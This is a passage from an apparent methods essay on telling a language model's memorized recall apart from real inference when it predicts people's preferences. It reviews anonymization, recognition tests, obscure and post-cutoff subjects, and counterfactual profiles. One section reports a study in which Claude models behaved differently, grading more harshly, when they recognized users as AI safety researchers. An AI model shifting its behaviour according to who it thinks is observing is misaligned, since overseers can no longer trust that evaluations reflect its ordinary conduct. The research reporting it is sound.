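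They measured the effect on almost 2,500 calls. GPT-4o-mini estimated from each transcript how likely the rating agency S&P was to downgrade the company's credit within a year. The calls all took place after the model's training cutoff in October 2023, so it can't have memorized the downgrades. An estimate one standard deviation higher was associated with a 6.1-point higher probability of a downgrade with the original transcripts, 4.7 points with placeholders, and 4.9 points after repeated masking and paraphrasing. Anonymization therefore removed roughly a fifth of the predictive strength even though the model had no memorized downgrades to recall. A researcher who had only older calls might have taken the same drop as proof that anonymization had removed recall.

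Some of the fall measured by Wu, Yang and colleagues may still be due to the model losing the use of what it learned in pretraining, not just evidence in the prompt. The model can't have learned about a downgrade that hasn't happened yet, but it may have learned that the retailer has been in trouble for years, and it needs the name to use that knowledge. Someone who wants to predict downgrades has no reason to exclude it, but in a test of how well a model would predict a stranger's preferences, anonymization is supposed to prevent the model from recalling other facts about the person.

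Another experiment gives some idea of how much each contributes. They masked everything except one kind of detail and reran the predictions. Keeping only numbers and dates brought the figure back up to 5.8 points, as did keeping only the names of companies, people and groups. Keeping only places gave 4.9. Any reader can use numbers as evidence, although exact figures can also help a model identify the company. Names are useful mainly to a model that already knows something about who or what they refer to. For the senator, this is a good argument for leaving amounts in, because "wants a top tax rate of 15%" is much better evidence than "wants a lower top tax rate".

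Masking also changed how the model interpreted the remaining text. The researchers had it rate ten kinds of credit risk and quote a passage to support each rating. Without names and numbers, it often quoted a different passage. Even when it quoted the same passage, it tended to rate the risk higher. By the researchers' estimate, these changes in interpretation accounted for almost 60% of the lost predictive power. Masking could also change how a model interprets evidence about preferences. For example, it might interpret opposition to a farm bill as hostility to farmers if masking hides the fact that the speaker represents a farming state.

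One way to separate lost recall from lost information is to repeat the masking with a model that has nothing to recall. Lu and Setiawan (2026) did this in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, using 2,554 claims that fact-checkers had judged true or false. Qwen3-14B, whose training data covers the events, judged the claims without any supporting documents. Masking names, places and dates reduced the share of true claims it accepted from 42% to 13%. Its overall accuracy only fell from 71% to 68%, because most of the claims were false and it rejected more of them. Overall accuracy could hide a similar change in an evaluation of preferences, so researchers should report accuracy separately for questions where the person agrees with the majority and questions where they don't.

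For comparison, Lu and Setiawan used GPT-2-XL, which was trained on text collected up to 2017, before nearly all of the claims. The share of true claims that it accepted rose from 39% to 69% after masking. They conclude that Qwen's fall came mostly from lost recall. But GPT-2-XL judged the claims poorly even with the names, accepting 39% of the true ones and, by the reported figures, about 29% of the false ones. Masking could do little harm to GPT-2-XL's performance because the model could barely use the information that masking removes.

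Some of the masked claims were also impossible to check. In one about a COVID-19 vaccine, the software had labeled the disease as a person, so the masked claim was that an unnamed country had developed a vaccine to fight an unnamed person. Part of Qwen's fall may therefore be due to lost information after all.

A researcher who studies famous people can avoid the weak comparison model by using the same model on strangers. The drop in accuracy from hiding a name is A(name, evidence) − A(evidence). For strangers, it reflects only lost information or stereotypes that the name suggested. Subtracting it from the drop for famous people gives an estimate of what recall contributes:

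recall effect = (drop for famous people) − (drop for strangers)

Suppose hiding names and other identifying details lowers accuracy from 88% to 76% for senators and from 70% to 65% for private citizens with similar profiles. Subtracting the 5-point drop for private citizens from the 12-point drop for senators leaves 7 points for recall. This estimate will be too low if the model still recognizes some of the senators. If it recognizes half of them and recalls their views just as well without the name, the 7 points come entirely from the other half, and recall might be worth about 14 points for the senators it no longer recognizes.

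The drop in accuracy after hiding the name understates the model's reliance on recall if the model can still identify the person, and overstates it if hiding the name also removes useful information. These errors can cancel out, so a plausible-looking drop may still be misleading.

### Asking the model who the person is

Researchers can check for re-identification by giving the model the anonymized evidence again, in a separate conversation, and asking whom it describes. In the recall query, by contrast, they supply the name and ask for the answer. They can then report accuracy separately for people the model recognized from the evidence and people it didn't.

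The film-review researchers did this for GPT-4's predictions of each film's overall score on IMDb. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual scores:

| Version of the plot | Films GPT-4 could name | Films GPT-4 could not name |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.680 | 0.460 |
| Names replaced | 0.682 | 0.216 |
| Summarized | 0.621 | 0.232 |

Anonymization barely affected the predictions for films that GPT-4 could still name. It worked mainly by reducing the number of films GPT-4 could name. An average over all the films would have combined the predictions for recognized films with the much weaker ones for unrecognized films.

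The same thing could happen with preferences. Say a model recognizes the person behind 60 of 100 anonymized questions and answers 54 of those correctly, or 90%. It gets 26 of the other 40 right, or 65%. Its overall accuracy is 80%, but 65% is closer to what one could expect for strangers. The 65% may even be a little too low, because people with bland or conventional profiles are harder to recognize, and their profiles may also give a model less to infer from.

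A model can give the correct name without recognizing the individual. For example, it may answer "Rand Paul" whenever a profile sounds libertarian. Researchers can test for this by including profiles of private citizens with libertarian views. If the model answers "Rand Paul" just as often for them, it has recognized only a type of politician.

A model that fails to name someone may still have recognized them. It may refuse to identify a real person, or it may fail to produce a name that it could have picked from a list. Asking a multiple-choice question as well as an open one helps with the second problem.

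GPT-4 may have associated some original film plots with good or bad reviews even when it couldn't produce the title. Its predictions correlated at 0.460 with the actual scores of films it couldn't name from their original plots, about twice the correlation for films it couldn't name from altered plots. Part of this gap may exist because altering the plots removed useful information, and the 0.460 comes from only 15.5% of the films.

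*Revealing economic facts* (2025) makes this more plausible. It estimated economic statistics for regions and companies from a model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes internally while reading a prompt. These estimates were often substantially more accurate than the model's own answers, particularly for less common statistics. A model can therefore have usable information that does not appear in its answer, which is one reason to look for internal signs of recognition as well.

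Memorization can help the model even when it guesses the wrong name. If the model mistakes Hale for another libertarian Republican, it may answer many of the questions correctly by recalling that senator's views. Researchers who count only exact name matches as recognition would then put these answers in the unrecognized group and overestimate how well the model predicts strangers.

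## What do obscure and newly prominent people show?

Hiding a famous person's name works only if the model can't tell who the person is. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing the model on people it has learned nothing about, because it then has nothing to recall even if the prompt names them. If a model correctly predicts what an unknown county councillor thinks about police access to phone records, it must have used the evidence, a stereotype or the answer most people give. The blank prompt and a baseline for the councillor's party help to distinguish these.

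Suitable people are hard to find. A researcher has to show that the model has memorized nothing about them, and they should resemble the famous people in other respects.

### How fame affects recall

Models recall a fact more reliably when it appears more often in their training text. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) searched training data for documents that mention both a trivia question's subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM-176B, one of the largest open models at the time, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

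Human annotators who had the background text did best on the questions about rare facts, so those questions were not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also deleted all the matching documents for a sample of questions, about 30% of the training data, and trained a smaller model on the rest. It did much worse than a model trained on everything, but only on questions that had many matching documents before the deletion. Having more matching documents therefore probably causes a model to answer more accurately.

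When very few documents mentioned the subject and the answer together, the number of documents mentioning the subject no longer predicted whether models answered correctly. Even a famous senator may have left almost no record of their views on licensing hairdressers, while a state legislator may be well documented on the one issue that got him into the news. Researchers should therefore look for obscure combinations of person and question, although a model can still infer a famous person's answer from other facts about them.

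*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) measured popularity by Wikipedia page views instead, which is much easier than searching the training data. Its dataset, PopQA, contains 14,000 factual questions. A version of GPT-3 correctly answered only 19% of the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, and a far smaller model answered 15%, so size helped mainly with popular subjects. For some kinds of question, such as those about a person's nationality, popularity made little difference because the models could guess from the name.

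These models are long out of date, but popularity still matters for several recent ones. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4 produced 47% of the known facts about the most popular entities and 34% of those about the least popular, and DeepSeek V3.2 produced 47% and 35%. Llama 4 Scout produced about 9% regardless of popularity. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) scored the factual accuracy of longer texts, and GPT-5 got 0.74 to 0.88 on popular entities and 0.50 to 0.63 on rare ones. Neither paper tested people specifically.

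Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined popularity and model size in one formula. They had 38 models list scholarly references on 24 topics, checked how accurate the references were, and fitted this curve to 16 of the models:

quality = σ(α · log₁₀ P + β · log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of the model's parameters and S is the number of publications on the topic. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, and α, β and γ are constants estimated from the data. The curve explained 60% of the variation in quality. In its steep middle, making a Llama model ten times larger raised the score by about 0.22, while ten times as many publications raised it by about 0.08.

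The curve is nearly flat at the bottom, which would explain why larger models did little better on the rarest facts in PopQA. *LMEnt* (2025) found the same pattern among small models trained on identical data. But for a person at the edge of the steep part, a larger model could have memorized facts that a smaller one has not. The curve's numbers describe references rather than opinions, so they don't apply to senators' opinions.

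### Measuring obscurity for each model

A person's reputation is a poor guide to whether a model will recognize them. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested 36 models' knowledge of various names. Only about one model in eight recognized an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, while nearly all of them could describe a popular open-source tool in detail. Earlier work by Li found that citation counts explained only about a third of the variance in whether a model recognized a researcher.

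Researchers also can't find people unknown to the models by going down a list of celebrities. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) took 995 people with the most-viewed biographies on English Wikipedia. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna each recognized between 93% and 99% of them. Each model recognized at least 89% of even the least-viewed third.

However, a model that recognizes a person does not necessarily use memorized facts about them. Wang and Song gave models short texts that left out the person's occupation, such as a sentence about the singer Sheryl Crow's long walks and vegetable garden. They told the models to use only the text and to answer "cannot determine" if it didn't contain the answer. When asked for the occupation, two models always answered "cannot determine". GPT-5.6 Luna gave the famous person's real occupation in 17% of cases and never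 did this for invented names.

The effect was much larger for people with sustained attention on Wikipedia (30.7 percentage points) than for people whose page views spiked in a single month (7.3 points). It differed by only 6 points between the most- and least-viewed thirds, which was not statistically significant. Steady coverage may therefore matter more than total attention, although the effect also varied by profession, and the group with sustained attention may have included more musicians and politicians.

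Recognition tests also produce false alarms. Gemini 3.8 Flash claimed to recognize about 20% of invented names, and GPT-5.6 Luna about 15%. Some of these names may belong to real people, since Wang and Song excluded only those with entries in ten or more Wikimedia projects. A researcher testing whether a model recognizes a county councillor should also test it on invented councillors.

A list of people too obscure for models to recognize can also go out of date when a new model appears. In 2026, several people with modest online followings reported that Claude Fable 5, a large model from Anthropic, recognized their names and described their work with web search off. These reports are anecdotes, and people whom the model didn't recognize had less reason to post about it. But some of the people who posted got an answer only after urging the model to guess, so a first reply of "I don't know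 this person" is weak evidence that the model has memorized nothing about the person.

### Predicting ordinary people

The easiest way to rule out recall is to collect answers from private individuals and keep their names out of the prompt. Ma and Powell (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, had 376 US adults rate their agreement with 64 statements on a five-point scale. They then gave GPT-4o some of a participant's answers and had it predict one of the others.

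When given the answers to the eight most similar statements, GPT-4o was right 45.2% of the time, compared with 29.4% by chance. To check whether it was copying the answer to the most similar-sounding statement, Ma and Powell also gave it answers on dissimilar topics, such as climate change when the question was about guns. Its accuracy was still 41.9%.

These figures look low partly because the known answers limit how well anyone can predict the rest. Ma and Powell trained a statistical model on the participants' data, and it got only 49.6% right from the same eight similar statements. GPT-4o came within about five percentage points of that without any training on these people.

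Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, allowed for a different limit, that people don't always give the same answer twice. They interviewed about 1,000 people at length, had a language model answer a social survey as each of them, and asked the participants to take the survey again two weeks later. The model was 85% as accurate as the participants were at repeating their own answers. This figure is the model's accuracy divided by the participants' consistency, so the share of answers it got right was lower. For example, if participants repeat 80% of their answers and the model matches 68%, its normalized accuracy is 0.68 / 0.80 = 85%.

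Neither result shows that a model reasons about the individual rather than the type of person. Ma and Powell adapted their statements from Pew Research Center surveys, and a model's training data probably includes a great deal about which opinions Americans tend to hold together. Using those patterns to predict a stranger's opinions is close to stereotyping. GPT-4o also exaggerated how closely opinions are linked. The correlations between participants' answers ranged from −0.65 to 0.76, while many of those implied by GPT-4o's predictions were close to −1 or 1.

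*What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) compared group labels with evidence about the individual. The study used votes by 5,775 users of Debate.org, a website for debates on a wide range of topics. Nine fairly small open models predicted each user's later votes. The prompt included either no information about the user, a demographic profile, the user's earlier stances, or both the profile and the stances. The researchers removed earlier stances that were nearly identical to the question.

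The table gives the average macro F1, a score that weights "agree" and "disagree" equally and is about 50 for random guessing:

| Topic | Nothing | Demographics | Earlier stances | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All topics | 50.5 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 57.8 |
| Religion | 50.0 | 63.1 | 62.3 | 65.7 |
| Politics | 50.1 | 57.5 | 56.8 | 58.5 |
| Sports | 46.4 | 48.4 | 52.3 | 51.8 |

On religion and politics, the profile was at least as useful as the earlier stances because it included the user's political and religious ideology. A model told that someone is a libertarian agnostic doesn't need many examples of their stances. On sports, where such labels are little help, the earlier stances were more useful than the profile. Questions about taste may therefore be better than political ones for testing whether a model uses evidence about an individual.

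The models may have seen the votes in training even though the voters were obscure. Debate.org was public, the votes date from 2007 to 2018, and other researchers had already released them as a dataset. Malone and colleagues did not test whether any of this was in the training data. Widespread recall seems unlikely, since the prompts contained no usernames and the scores were modest even with both kinds of information. A new survey would still be a better way to test predictions about people the models don't know than a forum archive.

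### People who became prominent after the cutoff

A private citizen differs from a senator in many ways besides fame, so someone who entered public life after the training cutoff is often a closer comparison. A senator first elected after the cutoff has the same job as Hale, belongs to a party and votes in public. Researchers can label her preferences from the same kinds of records they use for Hale, and the records made after the cutoff can't be in the model's training data.

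But most new senators already have a public record when they take office. A new senator may have been a mayor, a prosecutor or a radio host, with years of interviews and posts in the pretraining text. Comparing the model's name-only predictions for her with those for an invented senator from the same party can show whether the model had already learned something about her.

The cutoff may also be uncertain, because a developer may not publish one and later stages of training can add newer text. Testing the model's recall of dated political events, with a query like Gao and colleagues', would be safer than relying on the developer's date. The researcher also has to switch off web search, as with anonymized people.

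*Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026) compares people on either side of a cutoff, but it tests how well models infer ethnicity rather than preferences. Gemini 3.0 Flash guessed the race of North Carolina voters from their names and home cities. It was right for 81.8% of voters who first registered in 2025, after its training data was collected, and for 84.5% of those who had registered by 2010. If the model had been recalling entries from the state's voter file, its accuracy should have been much lower for the new voters.

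Each group had only 400 people, so a 95% interval for the 2.7-point difference runs from roughly −2.5 to 8. A moderate effect of recall would fit the data too. Dasanaike balanced the groups by race but not by age, and people who registered in 2025 are probably younger. New registrants also aren't necessarily new to the internet. A 40-year-old who registers after moving to North Carolina can't be in the older voter file, but she may have had a public profile online for years.

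Dasanaike also recombined first names and surnames of voters from the same racial group. The model was slightly more accurate on these invented names than on real ones (84.5% against 82.0% in North Carolina and 84.2% against 83.2% in Florida), so it evidently relied on general associations between names and groups. Similarly, a model could predict preferences equally well before and after the cutoff by applying stereotypes to everyone. Equal accuracy would count against recall, but it wouldn't show that the model had inferred anything from the evidence.

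Researchers can learn more from newly prominent people by testing two models, one trained before they became known and one trained after. Suppose the name-only score for a group of new senators rises from 58% with the older model to 74% with the newer one. The newer model may be better at guessing, so the researchers also test state legislators who have stayed obscure, and their score rises from 60% to 63%. Subtracting that 3-point gain from the senators' 16-point gain leaves 13 points that probably come from what the newer model learned about the senators.

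### Matching famous people with obscure ones

A model may predict senators better than strangers because it recalls their views, but also because senators are easier to predict. They have a party line to follow and a record to defend, so their views tend to be more consistent than other people's. Kreutner and colleagues got good predictions for members of the European Parliament just by assigning each member their group's position. A model like GPT-4o, which overstates how closely ordinary people's opinions are linked, should make fewer mistakes about politicians.

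Labels are also harder to check for obscure people than for famous ones. A senator's position on phone records may appear in a speech, a vote and several interviews, which a researcher can compare. The only record of a Debate.org user's position may be a single click from 2011. Errors in the labels lower the model's score for obscure people even when it infers their preferences well.

Matching reduces these differences by pairing each famous person with an obscure one who is similar in other respects. Hale's match could be a Republican state legislator with a similar voting record. For both people, the model should get the same number of examples on the same topics and the same question, because some questions divide a party and others don't. The researcher would then confirm that the model recognizes Hale but not the legislator.

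Some differences will remain, and a statistical model without any pretraining can help estimate them. Suppose a language model gets 85% of the answers right for senators and 72% for their matches, while a simple model fitted only to other people's answers gets 76% and 70%. The simple model contains no information about any senator, so its 6-point gap suggests that senators' answers are easier to predict. Recall might account for the other 7 points of the language model's 13-point gap. This is a rough estimate, since a language model may also make better use of the consistency in senators' views.

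Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues used matching in 2026 to study user awareness, meaning whether a model changes its behaviour because it recognizes the user. They gave Claude models the identity of one of 280 users:

- 70 well-known people in AI, many of them safety researchers
- 70 invented people with the same employers
- 70 celebrities from other fields
- 70 ordinary Americans

The invented colleagues help separate the effect of a famous name from the effect of an employer such as Anthropic. With the well-known AI figures, Claude's confidence that it would act as it had said was 1.4 points lower than with ordinary Americans, and it graded answers slightly more harshly. With their invented colleagues, both changes were in the same direction but smaller. If only the famous researchers had been compared with ordinary Americans, the whole effect would have seemed to come from fame.

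This experiment measured changes in the model's own behaviour, not predictions of anybody's preferences. To measure the accuracy of such predictions, researchers need real obscure people, since invented ones have no preferences.

The researchers' judgments of fame were also an imperfect measure of whether the model recognized someone. When Zhong and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 what it knew about the user, it recalled specific achievements for only 61% to 71% of the famous people, even though the prompt included their names and professional backgrounds. A comparison that counts the rest as recognized will underestimate the effect of recognition.

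The averages also hid large differences between individuals. Only 23 of the 280 identities were safety researchers, but they were eight of the ten identities with the largest total effect on Claude. Safety researchers were again eight of the top ten when the experiment was repeated with GLM-5.2, an open model from another developer, but the largest changes came from different people. A study of only a few famous people could find a large effect or almost none, depending on whom it included and which model it tested.

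## What do opinions missing from the training data show?

A researcher can rule out recall of an opinion and still test a model on famous people by using opinions they first expressed after its training cutoff. Even a model that memorized everything Senator Hale said before the cutoff can't recall an opinion he first expressed afterwards.

Researchers call an opinion "held out" in three quite different situations:

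- They left it out of the prompt, but it was public before the cutoff.
- The person first stated it after the cutoff.
- They asked the person privately, and nobody published the answer.

If an opinion was public before the training cutoff, the model may well have learned it. Only post-cutoff opinions and private answers are strictly held out, meaning they were in neither the training data nor the prompt.

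### Leaving votes out of the prompt

Machine learning researchers usually split their data into a training set and a test set, and hide the test set from the model while it learns. This works well for a model trained from scratch, which learns only from the data they give it, but a language model has already been pretrained when the researcher makes the split. Say Hale cast 50 votes in 2022, and the researcher puts 40 of them in his profile and holds back ten. A model with a 2025 cutoff may have read about all 50, so the split only stops it from copying the ten answers from the prompt.

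Splitting votes by date helps rule out memorization only if the test votes come after the model's training cutoff. In *Political Actor Agent*, Li, Gong and Jiang (2025) split their data by date to predict votes by 432 members of the US House of Representatives. Each member's profile contained biographical details, facts about the district, bills the member had sponsored and 20 votes from the earlier part of the data. The model first predicted the votes of party leaders and other influential members, then used these predictions to help predict everyone else's. With GPT-4o-mini, the system got 91% to 92% of the later votes right.

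Li and colleagues don't report the models' cutoffs or the dates of the test votes, but one can estimate the vote dates. The votes come from two Congresses that sat from January 2021 to January 2025, and the researchers used Wikipedia pages from March 2024. If the votes also end in March 2024 and are spread evenly over time, the largest test set (the last 40%) begins around December 2022 and the smallest (the last 20%) around August 2023.

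*Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging* (Le Mens and Gallego, 2023) lists October 2023 as the end of GPT-4o's training data, and OpenAI gives the same date for GPT-4o-mini. The training data for Llama 3 70B, the other model that Li and colleagues tested, ends in December 2023. All the test sets therefore probably begin before these cutoffs, and most votes in the largest set probably predate them. Even if the data ran to January 2025, the last 40% would begin around May 2023.

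The profiles may have leaked answers too, since a Wikipedia page from March 2024 can mention how a legislator voted in 2023.

Older methods lost accuracy when they had fewer votes to learn from. One fell from 86.1% to 80.9%, while the GPT-4o-mini system's accuracy hardly changed. Li and colleagues conclude that their system works well with limited data. Pretraining could produce the same pattern, because changing the split between training and test votes doesn't change the model's pretraining data. The profiles also contained 20 votes regardless of the split.

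Li and colleagues checked whether pretraining explained their results. Replacing names and bill numbers with random numbers lowered accuracy from 91.8% to 90.8%, and swapping names between legislators with different views lowered it to 90.1%. Removing the profile lowered it to 78.6%, so the model evidently relied far more on the profile than on the name. But details such as birthplace, education and committee seats could still identify a legislator. The model could also recognize a bill from its content and recall how each party had voted on it.

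*Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress* (2025) built virtual members of Congress with access to the real members' tweets from before January 2023, and those tweets may contain the answers. One of the bills it used was the American Rescue Plan Act, which Congress passed in March 2021, so members had nearly two years to tweet about how they had voted on it.

### When recalling the result lowers the score

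Recall can also make a model's predictions worse. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested ten recent models on 110 US Supreme Court cases from a collection that ends in June 2025. In each case, one justice wrote the Court's opinion and another wrote a dissent that answered the main legal question the opposite way. The model had to predict a justice's answer without the justice's name, using a profile of 14 tendencies, such as whether the justice applies legal rules strictly or considers the consequences. The researchers built each profile only from that justice's earlier opinions.

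Without a profile, the prompts for the two justices are identical, so the model is right about one and wrong about the other, and its accuracy is exactly 50%. But the models gave the Court's answer in 90.88% of cases, compared with 57.27% for always choosing the more common answer. Zheng and colleagues attribute this agreement to recall of the Court's decisions. Some of it may come from sound legal reasoning, and testing the models on cases decided after their training cutoffs would help to show how much.

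| Accuracy | Without a profile | With a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Justices who wrote for the Court | 90.88% | 82.94% |
| Justices who dissented | 9.12% | 40.55% |
| Overall | 50% | 61.74% |

The profile greatly improved the models' predictions for dissenters, but most were still wrong. Recalling how the Court decided probably biased the models towards the majority's answer.

Pairing opposite answers is a good idea because a model can't raise its overall score just by recalling who won. But it could still combine recall with the profile, for example by recalling that the conservative justices outvoted the liberal ones, classifying the profile as liberal and predicting the dissent. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned about the decisions and the justices' tendencies in pretraining, and suggest further tests with unfamiliar cases.

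### Votes and messages from after the cutoff

Wu and colleagues used their gun-control scale to predict votes on the 2022 gun bill, which were cast after the model's training cutoff. All the Democrats supported the bill, so the researchers tested the scale on 45 Republicans. Those the model had ranked as friendlier to gun control were significantly more likely to vote for the bill, even after the researchers controlled for general ideology.

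Republicans' records can explain differences among them that the party label can't. The model had ranked Pat Toomey, who had already broken with his party to back background checks, as the Republican most supportive of gun control. He then voted for the 2022 bill, as anyone familiar with his record might have expected.

Other researchers place politicians on an ideological scale by having a model read the politicians' own writing. *Measurement in the Age of LLMs* (2023) used GPT-3.5 to score 250 tweets by each senator, posted between 2009 and 2017. The model could have seen the tweets, and news reports about them, in pretraining. The prompts even instructed it to answer using its "knowledge as a language model".

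Le Mens and Gallego avoided this problem by using 899 tweets that members of Congress posted after GPT-4's cutoff in September 2021. The model rated each tweet from 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right) without seeing who wrote it. About 600 Americans rated the same tweets, and the best models' ratings correlated with theirs at over 0.9.

A 2024 revision of the paper added newer models. The tweets come from the Congress that first met in January 2023, while the training data for GPT-4o runs to October 2023 and for Llama 3 70B to December 2023. GPT-4's pretraining data can't include these tweets, but the newer models' data may. Researchers therefore have to compare the tweets' dates with the training cutoff of each model they add.

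Rating a tweet is also easier than predicting a preference, because the tweet often states the opinion. Le Mens and Gallego came closer to prediction by averaging the ratings of 100 tweets per senator. The averages correlated highly with the senators' voting records, even within each party. The prompts didn't name the senators, so the method could also work for politicians the model has learned little about. But the tweets and votes came from a Congress that began in January 2021, several months before GPT-4's cutoff, and some of the tweets may have mentioned the votes.

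A vote after the training cutoff can also express an opinion from before it. A senator may announce his position on a bill when a colleague introduces it, then vote on it two years later. Researchers who use recent votes, as Kreutner and colleagues did for the European Parliament, can't be sure an opinion is new until they have searched for earlier statements.

### Putting new questions to the person

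The most direct way to get an opinion that isn't in the training data is to ask the person for a new one. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and his colleagues did this with the philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), they fine-tuned GPT-3 on Dennett's works, continuing its training on this much smaller set of texts. They then asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, and collected four answers to each question from the model without selecting the best ones.

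The participants tried to pick out Dennett's answer from the five, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The 25 experts on his work were right 51% of the time, well above chance but far below the 80% that the researchers had predicted.

To test whether the model was copying Dennett's sentences, the researchers ran its answers through the plagiarism detector Turnitin and searched for strings of words that also appeared in his works. They found little overlap. However, such checks miss opinions that the model restates in new words, and Dennett had defended many of his opinions for decades.

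The experts also judged only which answer sounded most like Dennett. A model could imitate his style in an answer that contradicts his views. A closer test of preferences would have Dennett choose between two answers and the model predict his choice.

A question about robots shows why experts can't replace the person's own answer. Dennett's answer seemed to conflict with his early work, and more experts chose the model's answers than his. Both the experts and the model had learned his views from his publications, so the experts' expectations were a poor guide to what he thought when his answer differed from what he had published.

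Researchers can use private answers only until they publish them. Dennett's have been public since 2023, so newer models may have been trained on them, and he died in 2024, so he can't give new ones. Researchers could publish only the scores, but then nobody else could check the labels. Few senators would agree to answer dozens of questions, and those who did might be more candid in private than in public. If a senator's private answer differed from their public position, a model that correctly predicted the public position would be marked wrong.

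### A routine vote, a new issue and a change of mind

A model that correctly predicts a vote a senator cast after the training cutoff may still have inferred it from the senator's earlier record. How much a correct prediction shows depends on how the new opinion relates to the old ones.

Suppose Hale takes a position on three questions after the cutoff:

| Question | His record before the cutoff | His new position |
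|---|---|---|
| Should Congress renew farm subsidies? | Against, in several votes | Against |
| Should companies be free to fly delivery drones low over private land? | No stated position | Against |
| Should states license tattooists? | Against | In favour |

Although the vote on farm subsidies came after the training cutoff, he had already shown his opinion in earlier votes. A model that recalls those votes only has to predict that he will vote the same way again, so using a post-cutoff vote provides almost no protection against recall for this question.

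Such regularity can make votes predictable. *DRAssist* (2025), a paper on using language models in dispute resolution, reports that Guimerà and Sales-Pardo correctly predicted 83% of individual Supreme Court justices' votes without using the content of the cases. They used only past votes and the other eight justices' votes in the same case. Nobody forecasting a decision would have those eight votes, but the result shows that a method can predict most votes without reading any arguments.

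The drone question requires more inference. Hale dislikes regulation, which is a reason to let the companies fly their drones, but he may also care about property rights. A model could infer his answer from examples in the prompt or from a speech about pipelines in its pretraining data. The researcher can't tell which it used from the date of his answer, and still has to compare the name-only and evidence-only prompts.

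Models may also do worse on unusual issues than their average score suggests. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, had six models write justifications for 15 Romanian law proposals and compared them with the official ones. The models did well on standard proposals, such as those that put an EU directive into national law, but invented plausible reasons for politically unusual ones. The study doesn't measure how well models predict individuals, but the same difference could easily arise with votes.

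Recall and evidence can lead a model to different answers about whether Hale supports licensing tattooists. Suppose that after the training cutoff, an unlicensed hairdresser in Hale's state badly burned a customer, and Hale then told a local newspaper he had been wrong about licensing hairdressers. The prompt includes this interview but nothing about tattooists. A model that relies on his old record, or on what libertarians usually think, will predict that he opposes licensing them. It can infer the right answer only by using the interview.

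Even then, the researcher should run the blank prompt, in case licensing tattooists is simply the popular answer.

The evidence also has to suggest the answer without stating it. If the interview covered tattooists, the model would only need to read Hale's answer. But even a perfect reasoner would probably get the question wrong if the prompt contained no sign that Hale had changed his mind.

### Why changes of mind are hard to sample

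Changes of mind are rare, so they barely affect an average. Suppose a researcher collects 200 post-cutoff positions, and two models get these numbers right:

| Type of question | Number | Model that follows the record | Model that uses new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 160 | 152 | 152 |
| New issue | 30 | 18 | 18 |
| Change of mind | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| Total | 200 | 171 (85.5%) | 177 (88.5%) |

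The second model is far better at using evidence that conflicts with the record, but its overall score is only three points higher. Reporting the changes separately would show the difference, though ten cases give only a rough estimate. With seven right out of ten, the 95% interval for the model's true accuracy runs from about 35% to 93%.

Collecting more cases is difficult because researchers mostly learn about changes of opinion from journalists, who tend to report dramatic reversals by famous people on controversial issues. The news may never cover a senator who quietly starts to support a minor policy, such as licensing tattooists.

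Some apparent changes of mind have other causes. A senator who likes a bill may vote against it because of an amendment, or in return for a colleague's support on something else. Senate leaders sometimes vote against their own side's bill so that they can bring it back later. Researchers need to read what the senator said about the vote before they label it a change of mind.

Many real changes of opinion also follow the party. If most Republicans have moved to the same new position, a model can predict Hale's change from his party label. A change that sets him apart from his colleagues is much more informative, but rarer.

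If a researcher selects only people who changed their minds, a model that always predicts the opposite of a person's recorded position would get every case right. The researcher also needs people who had a similar reason to reconsider but kept their position. One way to find them is to list every senator whose state had a serious accident involving an unlicensed worker, and only then look up who changed position.

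Suppose 10 of 40 such senators changed their minds. Always predicting the old position is right for 30 of them, or 75%, which looks respectable. The researcher can instead average the accuracy for the two groups:

balanced accuracy = (accuracy for those who changed + accuracy for those who didn't) / 2

Always predicting the old position now scores 50%, the average of 0% on senators who changed and 100% on those who didn't. Always predicting the opposite position also scores 50%. To do better, a model has to distinguish the two groups.

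Gradual changes are harder to find because there is no single event to look for. Zheng and colleagues allowed for them by comparing several ways of combining a justice's past opinions into a profile. When the profiles were built from opinions each justice had written, a plain average raised accuracy by 11.7 points over having no profile, and giving more weight to recent opinions raised it by 11.9. Using only the most recent evidence on each tendency raised it by 8.8 points, perhaps because a single opinion is a noisy measure of what a justice thinks. Giving recent opinions more weight may have made little difference because the justices changed little, or because the 14 tendencies are too coarse to show how they changed.

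Researchers could also find unreported changes of opinion by privately asking public figures about positions they took years ago. They would have to ask more than once, to allow for inconsistent answers like those Park, Zou and colleagues found.

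## What happens when the profile contradicts the real person?

Real changes of mind are rare, but a researcher can easily invent one. A counterfactual profile keeps the famous person's name but gives him a preference he doesn't have. What the model recalls about him and the evidence in the profile then lead to different answers, so the model's choice shows which had more influence. Kreutner and colleagues' reversed speeches changed the proposals that politicians were voting on, whereas a counterfactual profile changes the description of the person.

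Paul McCartney, for example, has been a vegetarian since the 1970s and campaigns for other people to eat less meat. Suppose the profile in the prompt describes him as eating steak several times a week. If the model still treats him as a vegetarian, it is answering from memory instead of using the profile.

A researcher can also create a conflict by putting one person's existing evidence under another person's name. In this name-evidence swap, a socialist's four example choices might appear under Senator Hale's name.

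### Asking about consequences

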